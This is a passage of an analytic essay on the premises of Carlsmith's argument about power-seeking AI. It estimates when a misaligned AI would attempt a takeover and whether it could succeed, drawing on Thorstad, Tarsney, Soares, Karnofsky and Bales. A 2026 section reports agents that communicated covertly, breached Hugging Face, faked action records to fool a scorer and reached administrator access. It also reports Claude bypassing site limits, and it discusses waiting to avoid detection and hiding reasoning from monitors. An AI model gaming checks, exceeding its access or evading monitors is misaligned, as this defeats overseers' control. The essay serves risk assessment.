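Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold specifies how large and harmful the power-seeking must be, but it also requires the systems to succeed to some extent. They can't do that much damage unless they get past their developers' tests, the monitoring, and at least the first efforts to shut them down. The 65% is therefore a product of two probabilities. Someone could reach it by giving a 95% chance that deployed systems make some unintended bid for power and a 68% chance that the damage then passes $1 trillion. That person thinks attempts are nearly inevitable but that humans might well contain them. Someone who is less sure the systems will try, but thinks almost nothing would stop them early on, could reach the same 65% with probabilities of 70% and 93%.

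Carlsmith's 65% estimate rests mostly on how people are likely to behave. If the earlier premises are true, developers are probably building systems that would seek power once deployed, and those systems are useful enough to tempt someone to deploy them. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to do so despite the risk, which puts pressure on the others to follow or fall behind. International coordination looks unpromising, judging by climate change, and most of the harm from a failure would fall on future generations. Against this, people might respond well to warning shots, and the systems might have limited abilities or care only about the near future. Companies, regulators and markets would also have strong reasons to prevent a failure costing trillions.

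Little of this concerns whether the systems would want power. Carlsmith accounts for most of that doubt in premise 3, which he gives only 40%, partly because he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A reader who doubts the usual story about AI motives should therefore lower the probability of premise 3. Lowering premise 4 for the same reason would count the doubt twice.

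Damage is also a poor measure of how hard a patient system is seeking power. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system may behave well long after deployment because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk that humans will detect and correct it. Such a system could prepare for years without doing any damage, so premise 4 would look false until it and premise 5 came true in the same week.

### Thorstad's three claims

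The usual reason for expecting AI systems to want power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay switched on. Thorstad argues that people who appeal to this idea often support a weak claim and then rely on a much stronger one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three:

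- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

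Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. So Goal Realization can be true of money even if people aren't willing to rob banks for it. Thorstad does hope for a monthly salary, which is an ordinary case of Goal Pursuit. But very few people seek permanent control over humanity, and most wouldn't want it even if they thought they could get it.

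A split chain needs only Goal Pursuit at first, because a later premise covers whether the systems go further. A folded chain uses one premise to get from misaligned systems to the permanent loss of human power. The probability of that premise has to include the chance that the systems seek that much power, so anyone defending it needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Suppose misaligned systems have a 90% chance of seeking some power, a 30% chance of then seeking enough to disempower everybody, and a 50% chance of then succeeding. The premise should get a probability of 13.5%. Leaving out the 30% estimate, on the grounds that power is useful for almost any goal, gives 45%.

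Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) mentions that AI systems may start out wanting only somewhat more freedom or resources. Enough of them might together push humans aside, even if none wanted to take over the whole world. Carlsmith expects that these systems would at some point aim at takeover directly. If they never did, anyone making this argument would have to explain why nobody stopped so many modest gains from adding up.

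Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They need to show that systems will give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs the harm. Misalignment alone doesn't show this, because a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The usual examples of goals going wrong come from very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open with them. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, a scenario taken from Russell. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

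The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence because the model could not give anyone a tumour, so the question tested what it knew more than what it would do. Carlsmith's report had already argued that advanced systems will probably have to understand what humans want to be useful, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad accepts that moral understanding and moral motivation are different. But Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts a severe lack of moral motivation has to argue for it, and that an imperfect conscience isn't enough, since most people have an imperfect conscience too.

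Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed, roughly, that most ways of reshuffling rewards among the states an agent could reach favour keeping more options open. A switched-off agent has only one option, so most reshufflings also favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also proposes an odd fix, which is to replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. By the same reasoning, most reshufflings would then favour entering Dreamland. So either the danger is very easy to remove, or counting states is a bad way to predict what a clever agent will do.

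Thorstad's other objection is that a real agent's choices depend on the values it has, not on how many ways those values could be reshuffled. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings of Thorstad's values favour a crime, but that doesn't make Thorstad likely to commit one. This objection to the theorem seems right to me, since counting imaginary agents can't replace evidence about how training shapes real ones. But it doesn't show that catastrophic power-seeking is unlikely.

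*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is more favourable to the argument. It holds that disempowering humanity would be very useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, and that the step from there to an AI takeover should be taken seriously and perhaps given considerable credence. It also grants that we shouldn't expect an attempt if the expected downsides outweigh the benefits. Carlsmith makes a similar point about human restraint. Hardly anybody devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Our modest ambitions may partly reflect how hard it is for any of us to get a lot of power.

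### Tarsney on agents with unknown goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out what we can predict about an agent if we know only that it has some final goals, not what they are. Tarsney assumes the agent scores every possible outcome and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. Because we don't know the agent's goals, the model draws these scores from a random process that treats all outcomes alike and doesn't rule out any range of scores. In this model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

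If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to, because the extra ability might be useless for its goals. Tarsney calls this strict convergence. If an option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a large amount of money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1, which is absolute convergence. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get such an option.

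Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which options these agents are more likely to choose. The proof uses two kinds of influence that are hard to compare. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 25% chance.

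| Agent's scores | Average from ruling one out | Average from boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one terrible outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 for one wonderful outcome, 0 for the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't say which option the agent is more likely to pick without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the terrible outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the wonderful one.

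The results are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find that tempting, unless its prospects were already very good or seeking power had very serious drawbacks. In a world more like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to that much, Tarsney thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative.

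None of this refutes Thorstad, because Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Training might leave them averse to power, or aligned well enough to use it kindly. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's gain in power is at least partly another's loss.

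Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

Carlsmith's 2025 essay provides most of what that calculation needs. Carlsmith thinks an AI will seek power in the worrying way only if it makes coherent plans, considers going rogue, and cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers. The attempt also has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on planning and motivation, or come close, because people want AI that can run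 experiments and companies. It is much less clear whether the incentives will favour an attempt, and Carlsmith admits to having been too vague about this in earlier work.

The incentives depend on how much the AI values success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how much it dislikes failure, and how good its alternative is. Let S be the value of success to the AI after subtracting anything it dislikes about the route, F the value of a failed attempt, and C the value of continuing to cooperate. If the AI gives itself a probability p of success, the average value of trying is

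pS + (1 − p)F

It gains by trying if this is greater than C. Taking F from both sides gives p(S − F) > C − F, and since the AI prefers success to failure, we can divide by S − F. The AI therefore tries when p is above the threshold

p* = (C − F) / (S − F)

The units don't matter, so we can set the value of success at 1 and failure at 0. The threshold is then C, the value of cooperation. If C is 0.6, the AI seeks power only when its chance of success is above 60%. If C is 0.1, perhaps because the AI expects its developers to replace it next month, a chance above 10% is enough.

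Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting $10 million and a life on the run. If she values failure at 0 and success at 1, she gains by trying only if she values her present job and life at less than 0.5.

Some other cases, with made-up values:

| Case | S | F | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly content AI | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
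| The same AI, but it dislikes the lying that success would require | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 86% |
| AI that expects replacement | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same AI, but failure is much worse for it | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 55% |
| AI that is 99.9% sure it has already done its job | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| AI that would rather cooperate than rule the world | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Never tries |

The example of an AI that has almost certainly done its job comes from Bostrom, who imagined a system that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith notes that this plan becomes less appealing if it carries even a 1% risk that somebody shuts the system down and destroys its paperclip. The last row describes Thorstad's attitude to bank robbery, where no chance of success is high enough to make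 him try it. Conversely, an AI that thinks cooperating is even worse than failing will attempt a takeover however poor its chances.

People who disagree about AI motives often disagree about C, the value of cooperation to the AI. One commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that an AI could lawfully sell its labour and buy as many paperclips as it liked, whereas war is wasteful and could end with somebody shutting it down. Another puts the value of cooperation very close to zero, because the AI's values would have almost nothing in common with ours and humans wouldn't manage to commit to sharing the future with it. The commenter who favours trade adds that an easier takeover doesn't necessarily make an attempt more attractive, because the advantage of takeover over compromise may shrink at the same time, raising the chance of success the AI would need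 to justify trying.

If success is practically guaranteed, the AI can ignore F and needs only to prefer success to cooperation. This happens when a system has a decisive strategic advantage and can take over very easily in many different ways. Its dislike of lying or killing also matters less, because it can look for a route that involves little of either. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk mostly concerns this situation. Anyone who gets a high probability of power-seeking from that argument has therefore already assumed that overpowering humans would be easy.

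The assumption can be hard to spot in a formal model. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an AI that chooses between confronting humans and continuing its work at the risk of being shut down. Confrontation carries a penalty in the model but always succeeds, a simplification the paper states openly. A reader who used the model to estimate power-seeking, and then multiplied by a 40% chance of success, would be assuming both that confrontation always succeeds and that it fails 60% of the time.

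### Why attempts and success are not independent

An AI's chance of success affects whether it tries, so the people estimating the two premises can't treat them as separate questions. Suppose that misaligned systems get opportunities of every quality, with chances of success spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that they judge these chances correctly:

| Threshold | Opportunities on which they try | Attempts that succeed | Opportunities that end in success |
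|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| 10% | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |

The average opportunity has a 50% chance of success in both rows, but systems with a threshold of 60% pass up any with lower odds, so 80% of their attempts succeed. Multiplying their 40% rate of attempts by the 50% average would put the share of opportunities that lead to a successful attempt at 20% instead of 32%. Making cooperation more attractive still cuts that share from 49.5% to 32%, but the remaining attempts are more likely to succeed.

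The threshold also affects timing. If a system's chance of success rises slowly from zero as its abilities improve, it will first try soon after that chance passes its threshold. A system with a 10% threshold tries early and fails about nine times out of ten, which gives humans warning shots, while one with a 60% threshold waits much longer and then succeeds more often than not. A system may wait even past its threshold if it expects its chances to keep improving, because the option of trying later makes cooperating for now more valuable. Years without an attempt could therefore mean either that the systems are harmless or that they are waiting.

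Systems can also misjudge their chances. A system that tries to take power only when it puts its chance of success at 60% or more will try if it estimates 70%, even if the true chance is 20%, and it will usually fail. Early warning shots may therefore come mainly from desperate or overconfident systems, and stopping several of them wouldn't show that humans could do as well against a patient system that understands its position well.

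Someone who lowers their estimate of the probability that AI systems will seek power may also need to change their estimate of the probability that an attempt would succeed, depending on the reason. If they expect the risk of failure to deter the systems, they should raise the second estimate, because the systems would try only when their chances were better. If they expect training to have removed the systems' desire for power whatever the odds, they can leave the second estimate unchanged.

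## Estimating whether the attempt succeeds

Carlsmith, like Barnett, judges an AI's ability to take power against the resistance it would meet. Imagining a very intelligent AI released into today's world can therefore give the wrong probability of success. The estimate could be too high, because defences will have improved by the time such an AI exists, or too low, because many more factories, vehicles and weapons may run without people.

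Economists who study contests often use a simple formula. If A is the strength of the attacker and D the strength of the defence, the attacker's chance of winning is

P(success) = Aᵏ / (Aᵏ + Dᵏ)

Nobody can measure A or D for an AI takeover, but the formula helps to show what people disagree about. Doubling both leaves the probability unchanged, so only the ratio counts. The exponent k sets how decisive an advantage is:

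| Attacker compared with defence | Chance of success if k = 1 | Chance of success if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 33% | 1.5% |
| Equally strong | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as strong | 67% | 98.5% |
| Four times as strong | 80% | 99.98% |

If k is 1, the weaker side still wins fairly often. If k is 6, it hardly ever does.

### Opponents and resources

Carlsmith expects a world with APS systems to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and resisting bad behaviour by AI. Some of this improvement would come from AI itself, including programs that don't plan at all, systems whose goals are limited to their current task, and more capable systems that humans have managed to make behave well in at least some settings. A misaligned system might also have to deal with other misaligned systems with different goals, which could get in its way or join it against humans.

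It is therefore hard to judge the danger from the number of systems alone. A hundred systems that mostly block each other may be less dangerous than one that nobody can stop, but a hundred that cooperate are more dangerous than any one of them alone. Carlsmith thinks humans would be in a tenuous position if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power and drove most of the world's science and economic growth. Humans would then have little trustworthy AI to defend them.

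A takeover would also need resources. Carlsmith discusses computing power, money, secrecy, automated machinery, human labour and political influence, partly to show how an attempt might stall. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to a large organisation with the best equipment. If developers needed an enormous training run to build the system, it may need an even bigger one to improve itself. New technology often takes laboratories, experiments and time, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. In an open conflict, an AI might survive conditions that kill people and have no fixed location to retaliate against, but it would be fighting in a world whose infrastructure is built around human needs.

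Few of these resources are necessary. A system that is bad at breaking into computers could earn money and rent them, and one without robots could pay people to do physical work. Multiplying the chances of getting each resource therefore underestimates the danger. Suppose there are three routes to control, each with a 20% chance of working. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 49%. If they all depend on the system staying hidden, the chance is closer to 20%.

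### Warning shots and the 40%

Humans can also strengthen their defences over time. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, while problems are still easy to correct. Serious incidents could then lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans that would seem unrealistic in calmer times. Accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Countries have also held back from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

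Noticing a problem is easier than fixing it, though. A developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people catch. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what humans would notice, so incidents could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause. People might then conclude that earlier systems misbehaved only because they were less capable. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, because a system may learn why power is useful at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught.

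Some companies and governments may also carry on despite knowing the danger. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were moving towards a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. If making an AI safe also makes it less capable, the people who use safe systems for defence will have worse tools than the attackers.

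Carlsmith settles on 40% for premise 5. He doesn't go higher because a trillion dollars of damage is far short of disempowering everyone, especially if AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from failures. But he also doesn't go lower, since the situation would already look dire by then and he is far from certain that the world would respond effectively.

A trillion dollars of damage would also be bad news about the defences. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the world's defences are strong and a 50% chance that they are weak:

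| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that misaligned systems do $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that they then overpower humanity | 10% | 60% |

The damage is three times as likely if the defences are weak, so once it has occurred, the chance that they are weak rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of overpowering, given the damage, is then 47.5% (75% of 60% plus 25% of 10%). Someone who forgets to update on the damage will average 60% and 10% and get 35%.

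Carlsmith doubts that a stand-off in which humans and AI systems share power would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. His estimate stops at 2070, so a stand-off in 2069 would probably count as a takeover attempt that hadn't succeeded.

### Soares on the narrow capability band

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks 40% is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that few levels of capability would let an AI do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everybody. He would say the same of ten trillion dollars.

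Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 39% chance of an outcome in that range, with trillion-dollar damage but no permanent disempowerment. The table shows two ways to reduce this to 5%, by moving the difference either to takeovers or to smaller failures.

| | Carlsmith's figures | Middle cases become takeovers | Middle cases become smaller failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage stays below $1 trillion | 35% | 35% | 69% |
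| At least $1 trillion, but no permanent disempowerment | 39% | 5% | 5% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 26% | 60% | 26% |
| Implied premise 4 | 65% | 65% | 31% |
| Implied premise 5 | 40% | 92% | 84% |
| Total for all six premises | 5.1% | 11.9% | 5.1% |

The probability of premise 5 more than doubles in both cases, but the overall risk rises in only one. A narrow band therefore implies a high overall risk only if the AI will usually get past the band instead of stopping short of it. Soares clearly believes it will, since his quick estimates for premises 4 and 5 are both 95%.

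Soares suggests two reasons why the band might be narrow. AI capability may rise very quickly, or the usefulness of thinking may change sharply as its quality slowly improves. In the contest formula, the first corresponds to fast growth in relative strength and the second to a high k. An attacker's chance of success rises from 1.5% to 98.5% after its relative strength doubles twice if k is 6, or twelve times if k is 1. If relative strength doubles every two years, the rise takes four years or 24 years respectively. If it doubles every month, the rise takes two months or a year. Either a high k or rapid progress could leave too little time for a trillion-dollar failure that people survive and learn from.

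Soares says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. He also argues that getting 90% of the way through the reasoning behind a powerful new technology doesn't give you 90% of its effect. Carlsmith finds the engineer example fairly convincing but is less sure of the claim about technology, since the first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet and it took time before one could cross the Atlantic.

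Carlsmith also notes that these stories depend heavily on exotic technology and almost unlimited hacking. He finds it harder to describe how an AI would defeat everyone using only persuasion, ordinary economic success or control of conventional weapons. Soares doesn't see this dependence as much of a problem, because he thinks such technologies will be available to any system that can think well enough.

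Carlsmith says he is sympathetic to the point about the band and has been considering a higher probability for premise 5, so that trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment go together more often. He gives no new figure. If he changed only premise 5, he would have to raise it to about 80% to bring the total above 10%, the level he announced in 2022.

They also disagree about whether society would react. Soares calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicts that governments won't even stop gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He thinks this research has very doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it, whereas AI has enormous businesses behind it. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling, but points out that the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked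 a strong reaction. People are often suspicious of strange new technology, and he thinks even an excessive backlash could help with AI.

Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humans stop it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could easily see this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. According to a summary of his reply, Soares agrees that such a disaster might change people's minds but doesn't expect it to happen, because an AI would need almost exactly the right level of capability to do that much harm and still lose. Their disagreement about how society would respond is therefore partly the same disagreement about how wide this band of capability is. If few AIs would fall within it, how wisely people would respond to them matters much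 less.

### Karnofsky on numbers without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, that AI could overpower people without being much smarter than them, by having more workers and more resources. He imagines a system that can do roughly any intellectual job a person can do remotely. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

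Karnofsky accepts that humans' ability to switch off computers would make a takeover harder for AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe to operate, with help from human allies or by deceiving the companies that run them. He is also not reassured by the idea that many companies and governments will have AI and keep each other in check, because if AI systems everywhere cooperate against humans, the outcome depends on the combined strength of each side. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can stay quiet until they see a chance to act together and then start fighting quite suddenly.

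The calculation depends on an AI needing far less computing power to run than to train. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million. They could still increase their number by earning money, but humans would have more time to notice.

The assumption that the AI systems will cooperate matters even more. Karnofsky is open about this. He sets aside the question of why they would attack and asks what would happen if humans kept building systems that worked together to overthrow them. His conclusion is therefore about a coordinated attempt, whereas premise 4 can be true if a few systems do great damage separately. Suppose a coordinated attempt has a 90% chance of success and an uncoordinated one has a 10% chance. If there is a 30% chance of coordination once premise 4 is true, the probability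 of overpowering is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

Somebody could thus agree with Karnofsky almost completely and still give premise 5 a lower probability than Carlsmith does.

### What each view takes for granted

The three views make different assumptions about the contest. The words in brackets show whether each assumption raises or lowers the probability of overpowering.

| Assumption about | Carlsmith | Soares | Karnofsky |
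|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Probably years of experience with risky systems before the most capable ones arrive (lowers) | AI might pass the critical threshold in as little as a weekend (raises) | Ability can stay near human level while the number of copies grows quickly (raises) |
| Concentration of capability | No single leader is necessary, but rival systems may obstruct each other (could do either) | One system can get far enough ahead to beat everybody (raises) | A huge population of systems acts together (raises) |
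| Physical industry | New technology often needs laboratories, factories and time (lowers) | Thinking is the main bottleneck, and an AI can hire people for physical work (raises) | AI systems need property and equipment but can acquire them (raises, though more slowly) |
| Strength of defence | Improves with AI and after incidents, though perhaps not enough (lowers) | Society wastes its warnings (raises) | Much of the AI that humans rely on joins the attack (raises) |

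The assumption about physical industry largely determines how long humans have to respond. Suppose they have a 3% chance each month of discovering an attempt and stopping it. They would then have about a 6% chance of stopping an AI that needs two months, and a 67% chance of stopping one that has to spend three years building factories. Widespread automation would remove some of this protection, because the AI could take over factories and robots that already exist.

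### Correction in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They never found a general way to do so during the period METR studied, and the check they were most concerned with wasn't part of OpenAI's version of the test.

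Early correction went badly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know about the board. Their team blocked one known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. This is close to what Carlsmith feared, since the repair removed a symptom and left the agents just as willing to cheat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

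Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Luck may also have helped stop the agents. METR found that many of their runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why so many stopped at once.

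OpenAI responded much more strongly once it understood what had happened. It locked away the weights of the main model involved (the numbers that make up the trained system). It paused a type of training on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also began requiring automated monitoring of the written reasoning its more capable models produce when they use tools in training and tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. By late August, some of the research was slowly resuming.

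This is mild evidence against Soares's view that warnings will achieve almost nothing, since an incident that did far less than a trillion dollars of damage led a large company to delay valuable work. But it was one company's decision about its own models, and it doesn't show whether governments would stop all the developers. It is also little evidence against Soares's doubt that many failures will do more than a trillion dollars of damage without ending in total defeat, because he can consistently expect plenty of smaller ones.

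*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes an October report in which Anthropic said that its AI system Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

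These incidents are better evidence about attempts than about success. They show that systems will sometimes pursue a task by taking access nobody meant to give them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The agents in July also did some of what Karnofsky's argument requires. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and METR found that together they reached milestones they probably couldn't have reached alone. But OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way, and a few refused to take part on ethical grounds.

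None of this makes premise 4 true. The break-in happened during an evaluation rather than in ordinary use, and OpenAI had switched off some normal protections for the test. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. So the rate of attempts in July is probably far higher than the rate for deployed systems. The total number of attempts by deployed systems might not be lower, though, because they do vastly more work, and a hundred times as many runs would cancel out a hundredfold fall in the rate.

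Treating the containment of these incidents as a success rate for humanity would be an even bigger mistake, because nobody in these cases was trying to take over the world. The July agents were trying to get a passing score, and they depended on computers that OpenAI could turn off. If humans had stopped 60 out of 60 real takeover attempts, a standard statistical rule of thumb would put the chance of a takeover attempt succeeding below about 5%, but these incidents can't support that estimate. An AI that was really trying to overpower humanity would be more patient and wait until its odds were good.

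The defenders weren't typical either. They were unusually weak because OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is encouraging, although OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident. But the defenders also had an advantage, because the agents wrote down their plans fairly openly. METR found that the agents put a lot of effort into faking records of their actions to fool the scorer, but showed no apparent interest in disguising their reasoning. Reasoning monitors would work much less well against a system that hid its thoughts.

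Cotra, one of the investigators, is more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks a future group of agents could keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and bring newer models into the group. Governments and armies might later depend on systems the group controlled. She expects AI will probably be able to establish the foothold within six months, and she isn't sure there will be another warning this clear.

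Her "50%" describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability that they would win. One commenter under the post listed ways an AI might physically defeat humans, from a robot coup to nuclear weapons, and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's forecast was only about the foothold. If so, premise 5 still depends on what happens after the foothold, including whether anyone finds it in time. Finding it could take a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that even with a search on that scale, Anthropic didn't discover a January incident until August.

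## Estimating whether the loss of power is permanent and catastrophic

AI systems that control the world one year may lose it the next, so the probability of overpowering only sets an upper limit on the probability of permanent disempowerment. The gap between the two depends on humans' chances of recovery in every later year. If h₁ is their chance of recovering in the first year, h₂ their chance in the second year given that they failed in the first, and so on, then

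P(permanent disempowerment given overpowering) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

The loss of power is permanent only if humans fail to regain it in every future year, so small yearly chances of recovery add up. If humans have a 1% chance of recovering each year, AI rule has about a 37% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. For the loss to be permanent, the yearly chance of recovery has to keep falling fairly quickly. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, humans have about a 19% chance of ever recovering, nearly all of it in the first five years.

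Anyone estimating permanence therefore has to decide first what humans would have to lose, and then judge how much leverage humans would keep just after the takeover and how fast they would lose it.

### How AI could gain power without humans losing it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, then considers whether humans would lose any. The answer depends on which kind of power is meant. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and *power-to* is the ability to do many different things. One person can gain power-to without others losing it. For example, when a researcher cures cancer and gets rich, both the researcher and the patients gain power-to.

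Instrumental convergence, the claim that things like money and technology help with almost any goal, is about power-to. The meaning of "power" changes partway through the argument that AI will gain power, that power always comes at someone else's expense, and that humans will therefore lose it. Repairing the argument requires showing either that AI systems will control humans or that humans will suffer from how the systems gain and use their abilities.

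Bales separates three kinds of loss. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses that power for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity has lost its influence over the direction of civilisation, whether it previously exercised that influence through elections or through a dictator.

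An AI might want to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. These motives give it a reason to dominate people only if its abilities fall within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A weaker system couldn't control people, while a much stronger one would have no use for their work and little to fear from them. The zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to control humanity might already be too strong to have a reason to. Even if the zone exists, a system might dominate people only while passing through it, and leave them alone once they were neither useful nor dangerous.

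AI systems could also disempower people by taking the land, energy and factories they depend on. This requires goals that take a lot of resources, but not a Goldilocks zone. A trading system that only has to give advice about one trade in the next minute needs very little, while one with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. In the extreme case Yudkowsky describes, an AI would have a use even for the atoms in human bodies. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such broad goals.

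Bales ends with ten claims that matter to whether powerful AI would leave humans radically disempowered. Some overlap with Carlsmith's early premises, so a reader who has reached premise 5 has already accepted some of the claims.

| Claim in Bales's list | If Carlsmith's premises 1–4 are true |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems are goal-driven | True, because APS systems plan in pursuit of objectives |
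| Some of them have broad goals | Open |
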